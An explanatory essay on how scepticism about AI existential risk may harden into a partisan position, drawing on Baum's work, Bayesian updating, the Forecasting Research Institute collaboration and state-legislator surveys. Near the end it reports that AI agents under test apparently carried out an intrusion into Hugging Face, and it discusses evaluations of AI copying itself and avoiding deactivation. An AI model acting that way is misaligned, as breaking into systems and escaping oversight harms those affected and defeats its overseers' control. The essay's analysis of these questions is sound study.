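# How doubt about contested future technology risks becomes a durable political position

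## What does it mean for doubt about a risk to become a political position?

People often argue about the dangers of a technology before anyone can test for them. Some of these arguments move from specialists into party politics, where a view about the danger can become a sign of party loyalty. Supporters of one party hold it, supporters of the other reject it, and new findings do little to change either side's view. Climate change in the United States is the familiar example. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on AI and human survival, raised the possibility that arguments about AI's risks could also become "tightly linked with one or more political ideologies".

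Much of the AI dispute concerns superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than humans in nearly every field, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across many fields and might lead to superintelligence. Experts disagree widely about both. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. An outsider cannot tell from this disagreement alone whether a given doubter has weighed the evidence or is protecting something.

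### Three separate doubts

Someone who says they are sceptical about AI risk may doubt that the technology will arrive (doubt about capability), that it would do serious harm (doubt about danger), or that the proposed policy would help (doubt about remedy).

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, doubts the capability of today's AI systems. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that developers can often game benchmarks, and that high scores are a poor guide to the real-world flexibility that general intelligence has historically meant. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), Marcus told a conference audience in December 2025 that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, were useful but would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised,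 though AGI still could.

Gary Marcus has a low opinion of AI, but he also fears its risks. In PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), he called for more than the industry's own promises. A week later, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, he predicted that AI would cause deaths. The two views are consistent, since part of his complaint is that nobody can reliably make language models act as people intend. His fear had limits, at least in 2023, when he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development but not a later, shorter statement about extinction. He described the risks to the Taipei Times (2023) as "maybe not literally existential".

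Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, holds nearly the opposite pair of views. He expects AGI around 2029, possibly sooner, though not from bigger language models, but he doubts the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book that building superintelligence would kill everyone. In his reply, *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel concedes that nobody can rule out extinction, but he objects to the step from "we can't rule it out" to "it will almost certainly happen". As he reads it, the case for that step depends on picturing a mind drawn at random from all possible minds. He agrees that such a mind would be unlikely to care about humans, but argues that real developers will start from some version of human values and give the system a purpose of serving at least some people.

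Goertzel also thinks a halt to development is next to impossible, so he doubts a remedy as well as the danger. But a person can have one doubt without the other. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still want the government to license large AI projects, for the same reason that people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom provides an example of doubt about the remedy alone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he accepts that superintelligence is feasible and that launching it would carry substantial risk, and then asks whether never launching it would be better for people alive today. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years with it if medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, the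 expected remaining life after launching is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years whenever *x* is below about 97%.

On these assumptions, a person could believe that disaster is likely and still reject a permanent ban. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, some delay is often worthwhile, but the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow. Under many sets of assumptions, he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. These results depend heavily on the ethical premise, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, not those of future generations. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told one critic that this is not the stance he would endorse all things considered.

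People who doubt a remedy for a risk are doubting a particular remedy, and they may support others. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed it as a permanent, unilateral ban, but he allowed that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, might be necessary, and he insisted on a federal AI agency. The headline "AI sceptic opposes AI ban" would have been accurate, but readers would have learned almost nothing from it about his views.

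### Doubt with another purpose

None of these three men is necessarily playing politics. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), distinguished intellectual from politicised scepticism. *Intellectual scepticism* is doubt expressed to understand a question better. *Politicised scepticism* is public doubt meant to achieve something else, such as avoiding regulation. Because the two differ in purpose, the same sentence can be intellectual scepticism from one person and politicised scepticism from another.

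Purposes are hard to see, and Baum admits that they can mix in a single remark. Political leanings can shape a scholar's honest doubts without the scholar noticing, and a lobbyist may sincerely believe the message they are paid to promote. Academics want to understand the world, but they also want careers. Baum's working standard is whether the conclusion follows from the analysis or the speaker picked the conclusion first (usually "don't regulate") and built the analysis to reach it. This standard is usable for a well-documented body of work, but it mostly yields guesses when applied to a single interview or speech.

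Baum describes two motives for politicising doubt about superintelligence. The first is profit, since a company with a lucrative and risky product gains if governments believe the science is unsettled. He traces this strategy to the tobacco industry's campaign of the 1950s, and people who dislike regulation on principle often join in. The second is a research field's wish to protect its reputation and funding. Early AI researchers made grand predictions that failed, and funding then fell. After the critical Lighthill report of 1973, Britain's Science Research Council slashed its support for AI. Researchers who remember such "AI winters" have a reason to play down talk of superintelligence that has little to do with whether the talk is right.

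Baum concluded that very little of this was going on in 2018. He found no advertising campaigns and few personal attacks, and much of the debate took place in peer-reviewed journals. In one ordinary scholarly exchange, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued that superintelligence was unlikely within 25 years and so did not merit attention yet. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that it merited attention even if it took longer. Etzioni had also included a quotation comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he apologised for it in a postscript. Baum contrasts this apology with the unapologetic character attacks in more politicised disputes.

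He did see hints. Some academics seemed to be shielding their field, and some technology executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, dismissed the worry while having an obvious interest in light regulation. But only two of the 45 AGI projects in a survey he cites dismissed concerns about risk. GCRI's *October Newsletter* described the finding as "small hints", with potential for much more if regulation became a serious prospect.

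This was one researcher's reading of selected examples. Baum calls them illustrative, and he grants that one observer's account of Zuckerberg's motives may be conjecture. He also leads an institute that studies catastrophic risks, and he takes it as given that superintelligence deserves some attention now. His estimate of how much doubt was political is therefore a rough one. The part of the paper that has aged into something checkable is his list of reasons why politicised doubt about superintelligence, if it came, could work even better than it had for other products:

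- **The builders are among the experts.** Outside scientists mostly assess the risks of tobacco and fossil fuels. In AI, many of the people who understand the technology best also build it, and they and their employers have an incentive to avoid restrictions. Baum compares this to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow the tobacco.
- **Doubt has deep roots in computer science.** Because of the AI winters, sceptics are plentiful even where no company pays them. Their independence makes them persuasive, and others can put their honest doubts to dishonest use.
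- **The uncertainty is hard to resolve.** Nobody can run a safe trial of a technology whose mere existence might be catastrophic, and no simple physics of intelligence stands behind the forecasts as it does for climate.
- **Some of the firms control media.** Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu were all working on AGI, and all had a hold on what people read that no cigarette maker ever had.

These are reasons to expect politicised doubt to succeed if someone attempts it, but much weaker reasons to expect the attempt. Most of them would also help alarm. People who build a technology have an insider's authority whether they fear its risks or dismiss them, and alarm can last as long as doubt when a risk can be neither proved nor disproved. We need evidence about today's doubters to judge whether events since 2018 have supported Baum's view.

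### From a speaker's motive to a party's position

Baum's definition concerns why a person speaks, while ARCHES uses "politicization" to mean a tight link between arguments and ideologies across a whole society. Either can happen without the other. A company could fund insincere doubt that persuades equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, which would be politicised scepticism in Baum's sense without a party divide. Or voters could all be sincere and still divide along party lines because they trust different leaders.

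Those leaders influence supporters through *party cues*. A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders or media that shows supporters which position is theirs. It can be a speech, a vote in Congress, or the tone a friendly television host takes. Cues save effort because few people have time to study AI safety, and relying on a politician whose judgement has seemed sound before is a reasonable way to form a view.

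Researchers can measure the result as a *partisan gap*, the difference in percentage points between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer to a question. *Polarisation* is the movement of two groups' views away from each other over time. Suppose that 60% of one party's supporters and 50% of the other's call a technology dangerous, a partisan gap of 10 points. If the figures a few years later are 75% and 40%, the gap has grown to 35 points and the parties have polarised. If they are 75% and 65%, concern has risen among both parties' supporters, but the gap is still 10 points and the parties have not polarised. One poll is enough to measure a gap, but detecting polarisation requires asking the same question at least twice, at different times.

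### How to tell that a position has hardened

A political position has *hardened* when people hold it because it belongs to their side and evidence has largely stopped changing their minds. A partisan gap alone doesn't show this, because parties attract people with different values, and people who differ in how much they trust business or government will differ a little on almost any new technology. No poll measures hardening directly, but three signs of it can be observed.

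One is that **the gap persists after new evidence**. A gap can also persist for reasons unrelated to party. In the invented example where both parties rose by 15 points, the gap stayed the same even though both sets of voters had plainly responded to something. The pattern is suspicious when evidence moves only one party's supporters or drives the two parties' supporters further apart. The evidence also has to bear on the disputed claim. Very little does when nobody has built the technology yet, so doubt can persist whatever party people support.

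Another sign that doubt has become a political position is that **better-informed partisans disagree more** than poorly informed ones. If people disagreed only because they lacked facts, those who knew the most should agree the most. When the widest gap is between the best-informed supporters of each party, information isn't resolving the dispute and may be making it worse, perhaps because people who follow an issue closely also hear the most party cues. The pattern was different in the survey of AI experts, where those least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. This suggests that learning about safety makes people more worried, but it could equally mean that worried people read more about safety. The finding also doesn't compare parties, so it can't show whether views have hardened along party lines.

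The last sign is that **members of the group are penalized for dissent**. A legislator may lose donors or a primary election, and an ordinary supporter may lose friends. Baum repeats a story from Sheldon Whitehouse, a US senator who campaigns for climate policy, about colleagues who opposed such policy in public but supported it in private. One of them told him, "Let's keep talking—but don't tell my staff. Nobody else can know." Whitehouse is not a neutral witness, and the colleague is anonymous, but if the story is right, that senator's public statements were no longer evidence of what he or she believed. Similar pressure exists outside political parties. ARCHES cites an argument that climate scientists may understate their risk estimates for fear of looking alarmist.

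Any one of these signs can have another explanation. Together they would be hard to explain without hardening.

All three signs apply to belief in a risk as much as to doubt about it. Baum's examples of politicised scepticism include concerned citizens who reject scientific findings that vaccines or nuclear power plants are safe, so their doubt supports alarm about a risk. He also expects that some AI companies may express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for nature. A party would show all three signs of a hardened position if its supporters all believed that AI will kill everyone, believed it more firmly the more they read, and shunned any member who questioned it.

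Doubt that has hardened into a political position might still be right. Hardening describes how people hold a belief, and people can hold a true belief for bad reasons. Baum, who worries about politicised scepticism of superintelligence, accepts that superintelligence may never arrive or may turn out harmless. He adds that even if it is a major risk, regulation could make matters worse, in which case the scepticism might do some good by blocking regulation.

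## Why does difficulty of testing leave doubt standing?

When nobody can test a claim directly, the evidence about it is usually weak, and even good evidence may not persuade someone who initially thought the claim very unlikely.

### How far should evidence move a doubter?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, meaning one chance of catastrophe for every four chances of none. The rule then takes one multiplication:

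odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a finding would turn up 60% of the time in a world heading for catastrophe and 20% of the time in a world that isn't, its likelihood ratio is 3.

Suppose a worrier gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a doubter gives it 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. Both learn of a new finding and agree that its likelihood ratio is 3. The worrier's odds become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%, and the doubter's become 3 to 999, or about 0.3%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 43, although neither made a mistake.

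More findings of the same strength would bring them together eventually, but the gap gets much wider first:

| Findings with a ratio of 3 | Worrier | Doubter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 42.9% | 0.3% | 42.6 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 0.9% | 68.3 |
| 4 | 95.3% | 7.5% | 87.8 |
| 7 | 99.8% | 68.6% | 31.2 |

The doubter needs seven such findings to pass 50%. A ratio of 1.2 per finding may be more realistic for ambiguous results about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and at that ratio the doubter needs 38 findings and the worrier needs eight. The findings also have to be independent, so seven newspaper articles about one experiment count as one finding.

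A gap that widens after new evidence is not a reliable sign of hardening, since here it widened between two people who both reasoned correctly. A fairer measure is the ratio of the worrier's odds to the doubter's. It starts at about 250 and stays there however many findings arrive, because each finding multiplies both sets of odds by 3. If the ratio grows, the two people are no longer interpreting the evidence in the same way. Opinion polls rarely allow this check, since pollsters usually ask people whether they are worried, not what probability they would give.

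By the same arithmetic, someone who is very alarmed would need a lot of reassuring evidence to change their mind. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% amounts to odds of 99 to 1. Someone who shared it would need to see five independent findings, each favouring safety by 3 to 1, before their estimate fell below 50%.

### What do quiet years prove?

Doubters can point to the years that have passed without a disaster, but how much those years count depends on what the worrier claimed. Suppose a worrier gives a 20% probability to the claim that AI carries a 5% chance of catastrophe every year, and 80% to the claim that it carries none. Ten years without a catastrophe would have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) if the first claim is true, and would be certain if the second is. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.6, so a decade without a catastrophe should lower the worrier's 20% only modestly, to about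 13%.

Now suppose the claim is that AI becomes dangerous only once it reaches a capability no system has yet. We would see ten quiet years whether this claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the worrier should stay at 20%. Arguments about superintelligence usually take this form.

A person can also partly believe both claims. If the worrier splits the 20% evenly between them, ten quiet years leave about 6% on the yearly hazard and 10% on the later danger. Most of the remaining worry is then about the later danger, which quiet years can't test. A doubter may think the worrier is changing the claim to avoid being wrong, and sometimes that is true, but an honest believer's worry would shift in the same way. Checking whether the worrier was already warning of the later danger at the start can distinguish the two cases.

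In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell use the space shuttle Challenger to show how a good record can mislead. Challenger flew successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster, and they argue that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster per flight would still survive nine flights about 39% of the time.

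Years without a disaster are even harder to interpret when people have worked to prevent one. The *preparedness paradox* is that successful prevention makes the original warning look like a false alarm. The usual example is the year-2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that computers would mistake 2000 for 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the threat had never been serious.

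Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the threat was real, and a 90% chance that repairs would prevent the failures if it was. A quiet New Year was then 90% likely if the threat was real and certain if it wasn't, so their estimate should have fallen only to 47%. If they forgot about the repairs and assumed that a real threat would cause failures nine times out of ten, their estimate would have fallen to 9%.

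None of this shows that the warnings were right. One way to test them is to compare places that made repairs with similar places that didn't. Critics of the spending have pointed to countries that did much less and also had little trouble. Nobody can make that comparison for human extinction, because there is only one world to observe.

The paradox is useful to alarmists too, who can say that their warnings prevented any disaster that fails to arrive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises some accounts of gradual AI catastrophe for describing societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would notice and resist, which makes those accounts less plausible. If he is right, a good outcome will be hard to interpret, because doubters will say the danger was small and worriers will say the resistance worked.

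### Why the same evidence can divide people

The worrier and the doubter have so far agreed about what each finding means, but people in real disputes often don't. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with identical starting beliefs cannot disagree once their conclusions are common knowledge between them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is the weak point.

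People who start with different beliefs can still disagree substantially after seeing the same unlimited evidence. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), by Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, shows that this can happen when people are even slightly uncertain how often each kind of evidence would appear if a claim were true and if it were false. Earlier results, in which shared evidence eventually produced agreement, had assumed that people know these frequencies.

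In a simplified example, testers run thousands of safety tests on AI systems, and 30% of the tests turn up something alarming. The worrier thinks a dangerous technology would produce alarming results about 30% of the time and a safe one about 10%. The doubter thinks testers look so hard for trouble that even a safe technology would produce 30%, and a dangerous one 60%. A million more tests would measure the rate more precisely and make both people surer of their opposite conclusions. People in the economists' model are less stubborn. They are nearly sure how to read the evidence but allow a small chance that they are wrong. Because they disagree about how likely the alternative readings are, a result that neither expected can leave them in permanent disagreement. Whether it does depends on the form their uncertainty takes.

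Two people can change their estimates of a risk in opposite directions after learning the same fact. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), by the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, shows that both can be reasoning correctly if their background beliefs lead them to interpret the fact differently. Suppose an AI company announces that its new model is dangerous. The worrier believes that companies hide bad news, so an announcement is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, and the worrier's estimate rises from 20% to 43%. The doubter believes that companies advertise danger to make their products sound powerful, and that a company with a dangerous model would keep quiet. The doubter therefore thinks the announcement is half as likely if the danger is real, and lowers an estimate of 0.1% to 0.05%.

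*Nature*'s editors have voiced a similar suspicion. In an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public debate about catastrophic risks, they argued that the image of all-powerful AI helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. But the 2014 result defends only the step from background belief to conclusion, so someone who treats every announcement of danger as marketing still needs evidence that companies behave this way.

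A shared theory limits this sort of disagreement, because people who accept it expect the same evidence. Baum thinks scholars are less likely to agree about superintelligence than about climate change because superintelligence has no simple physics behind it. Greenhouse gases let some wavelengths of radiation through more easily than others, and the resulting heat transfer is basic thermodynamics. Simple laboratory experiments can demonstrate both. Clouds, ice and oceans complicate climate forecasts, but the underlying physics is well established. Physics also helps researchers assess nuclear winter, the forecast that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet, although nobody will ever run the full experiment. Even well-established physics doesn't guarantee public agreement, since doubt about climate change grew in the United States while the evidence was improving.

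### Who has to prove what?

Governments have to decide what to do while people still disagree. The *burden of proof* is the rule for who must show what before a government acts or refuses to act, and the choice of rule often matters more than the evidence.

Courts in civil cases commonly ask whether a claim is more likely than not. By that standard, someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% has no case for preventing it, even if a new finding raises the estimate to 43%. Under a cost-benefit rule, either estimate could justify prevention. If the disaster would cost 100 times as much as preventing it, and prevention works, then prevention is worth paying for whenever the probability is above 1%. If prevention works only half the time, the threshold is 2%.

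The doubter in the earlier example needs seven findings to pass 50% but only three to pass 1%. If the loss were 1,000 times the cost of prevention, the threshold would be 0.1%, which the doubter would meet before seeing any findings. So two people who appear to be arguing about evidence may actually disagree about the threshold.

People who want to block a policy can exploit the difficulty of testing. In *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* (2008), the sociologists William Freudenburg, Robert Gramling and Debra Davidson argued that calls for scientific certainty can be a clever political strategy. Most scientific findings are probabilistic, so opponents who persuade an agency to wait for proof can delay most regulations, sometimes for decades, without winning the scientific argument.

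Casper and colleagues see a similar danger in calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and insisted that the state's approach rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand what risks AI poses beyond those of other computer systems.

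These requests are reasonable if someone can collect the evidence, but AI companies hold much of it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. If a government needs evidence of harm before it can require disclosure, and needs disclosure to get the evidence, it may wait indefinitely. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI rules to help people identify and study the risks. A doubter could support such rules without believing in any particular catastrophe.

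Casper and colleagues also invite readers to guess the origin of several quotations, including ones from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing the California bill. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but a request for more evidence is a poor guide to motive, because people make it both when they are stalling and when the evidence really is weak. Who stands to gain is a better clue. By their count, a prominent article calling for a high standard of evidence had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. That is a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

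*Big bang, low bar* argues that the bar for taking a possible catastrophe seriously should be low. It criticises *Nature* for dismissing the fears of Stuart Russell and other leading AI scientists without comparable expertise on the other side. This seems right, but taking a risk seriously might mean only paying for research, and a low bar for expensive action is harder to defend. If the imagined loss is large enough, almost any probability will justify almost any measure to prevent it, so whoever describes the worst disaster wins the argument. Prevention also harms people if Bostrom is right that delaying superintelligence would deprive those now alive of many years of life.

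### An attempt to find a test both sides would accept

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried about it, to look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

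The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held a one-to-one call with someone from the other side every two weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worrier 31. Participants and researchers together came up with about 250 ideas for test questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

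The sceptics and worriers disagreed almost as much as before about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worrier's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worriers lowered their estimates, but three of them gave the policy response to AI risk as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments had started to take notice.

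For the best near-term test, participants forecast whether METR, an organisation that checks AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could devise ways to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median pair, one sceptic and one worrier, started 22.7 points apart. A "no" would narrow the gap to about 19 points, but a "yes" would widen it to about 30, because the worrier would become much more worried and the sceptic would hardly move. Weighting the two outcomes by their probability, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap by about one point, or 5%.

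This pair's sceptic was unusually hard to persuade. A "yes" would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would affect their views. They didn't expect any, though, and the median sceptic gave this one a 1% chance of happening.

The two sides agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worriers, of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years. But the median worrier expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. These sceptics had little doubt that AI would become capable, but they doubted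 that it would be dangerous, particularly this century.

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median worrier's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, which is sensible. But two groups that trust different people can then follow the same events and learn different things from them.

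In answer to one question, both groups gave a 20% chance that by 2030 one US party's supporters would be at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority for the government. Such a gap would not have changed the median estimate of the risk in either group. That seems correct, because a partisan gap is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed, and its forecasts reach decades beyond the range in which anyone has shown much skill, so it is best read as a record of opinion in 2023. It still matters because the participants had time, pay and moderators, and party politics played no obvious part. If they barely converged, lasting disagreement about AI is not by itself a sign of partisanship. Such disagreement is also not limited to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* studied scholars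 who had worked with their opponents on other disputes. Only about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, and another 41% called the matter complicated.

Little has been resolved since. The METR question stays open until the end of 2030 unless an evaluator reaches that conclusion sooner, so a negative answer, which would narrow the gap, cannot arrive before then. In FRI's larger 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind announced in July 2025 that its Gemini model had reached the gold-medal standard. This is a reason to trust both groups' timing less, but it doesn't settle the argument about danger, since participants in the 2023 project had said that progress in many capabilities would barely change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

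### Do incidents work as tests?

Perhaps accidents will settle the matter if argument doesn't. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), AI agents that the company was testing probably carried out the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Participants in the 2023 collaboration had already explained how they would interpret similar bad news. They were discussing METR's question about whether an AI could copy itself or avoid deactivation, which is different from a break-in, but their reasoning also applies here. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James, said that the abilities might barely be present, that they need not lead to harm, and that finding them would push people to improve their safeguards. On this view, the intrusion was the kind of security failure that companies learn from.

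Some of the worriers thought a positive result would raise the risk because it would mean that dangerous AI was closer. They could see the intrusion as proof that developers were already losing control of systems far weaker than a superintelligence. Others would have been slightly reassured by a positive result because it would show that evaluators were catching problems in time. The Hugging Face case is less reassuring in that way because the trouble began during testing.

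In Bayesian terms, the worrier thinks such an intrusion is much more likely if AI will eventually escape human control than if it won't. The doubter thinks careless testing of hacking tools would produce one either way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. They can't use the intrusion itself to settle who is right about the ratio. Polls taken afterwards can measure whether public opinion changed, but not whether the intrusion justified a change.

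The intrusion did test some smaller claims. It is good evidence against the beliefs that AI agents couldn't break into a real company and that a leading developer could keep its agents inside a test. But extinction would require much more than these two failures, and a single incident provides little evidence about the rest.

Incidents would be better tests if people said beforehand how they would react, but people seem to be bad at this. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would think if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The worriers' median estimate of existential catastrophe in that case was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, which was lower than their estimate without such events. One worrier said 90% and another said 6%. Perhaps some thought that early disasters would frighten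 governments into acting. Even deadly incidents might not bring the worriers into agreement with one another, let alone with the doubters.

### The case for doubting what nobody can test

Doubters can rightly reply that difficulty of testing is no reason to believe a claim, and that it protects alarm from refutation at least as well as it protects doubt. If believers in AI catastrophe can interpret every possible result as support for their claim, no result is evidence for it. They can explain quiet years by saying that the dangerous capability hasn't arrived, treat every accident as confirmation, and attribute good behaviour in tests to deception.

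Bayes' rule makes this objection precise. A finding might turn up 60% of the time if catastrophe is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% should raise it to 43% after seeing the finding and lower it to 11% after looking and not seeing it. A worrier who would raise the estimate in the first case but doesn't lower it in the second is making an error. So is a doubter who counts every quiet year as reassurance but never treats an accident as a warning.

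The doubter can add that people could describe endless untestable catastrophes. A society can't pay to prevent all of them, so it needs a reason to choose this one. Scientists usually expect whoever makes a claim to support it, which has saved them a lot of wasted effort.

A detailed disaster scenario should also start with a low probability estimate. The FRI sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in sequence. If a disaster needs seven steps, and each has an even chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all seven is below 1%. One worrier answered that survival also requires many things to go right, so the same calculation could equally make survival improbable. Nobody has found a way to test which list of steps is right.

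The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, they call estimating the probability of AGI risk "not meaningful", because no past data exist to calibrate the predictions. The wide spread of the FRI estimates gives this view some support. At the start, the worriers' estimates ranged from 4% to 65%, and the sceptics' from 3% down to 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. But if the objection is sound, it applies to low estimates as much as high ones, so someone who accepts it can't offer one in a billion as reassurance.

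The reply shows that strong doubt about AI catastrophe can be sound practice, and that people who raise the alarm should say what would make them less worried. Many of the FRI participants could do so. The median worried participant's estimate of the risk would have dropped a little if METR found nothing by 2030, and to 2% if experts agreed on a theoretical solution for aligning AI with human aims.

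The reply doesn't show that governments should do nothing, because that depends on the threshold for action as well as the probability. Some of the sceptics made this point. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 32% for the median worrier. One participant classed as a sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

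## How does a new issue come to divide parties?

People can disagree about AI without party politics, as the forecasters in the 2023 project did. A dispute like theirs divides parties only when something leads members of the same party to take the same side. Legislators may fall back on party positions because a bill reminds them of an old dispute. Voters may play down a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy, or they may adopt their party's position, which the party may have reached partly by chance.

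### AI bills before the parties chose sides

American state legislatures took up AI before either party had a settled position on it. They considered about 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, and some that passed drew votes from both parties. To find out why, *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed legislators and examined the debates behind several of the new laws.

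They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response of about 2%. Staff could answer for their legislator. Most of those who replied wanted to act: 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96% said AI should be carefully managed. The parties differed more on some questions than on others:

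| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Would support a law on data privacy | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in product, news and content recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labour | 30% | 18% | 12 |
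| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% | 29 |

The gaps between the parties are small on AI in general and on uses they had not already argued over, such as self-driving cars, but large on policing, weapons and the power of government, where they already disagreed. Most Republicans (53%) preferred that governments monitor AI and offer incentives without formal regulation, and another 8% preferred to let companies regulate themselves.

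Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so a gap of less than roughly 17 points between them could easily be due to chance. The 6-point gap on social and ethical risks is compatible with no gap among all legislators, but also with a gap of 20 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gaps of about 30 points, though they could still be misleading if the 2% who replied held unusual views.

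Jacobson and colleagues then studied four cases in which states had passed laws regulating AI, looking for *partisan triggers*, features of a policy debate that make legislators fall back on party positions. They propose four triggers: how people define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which policy area the issue belongs to.

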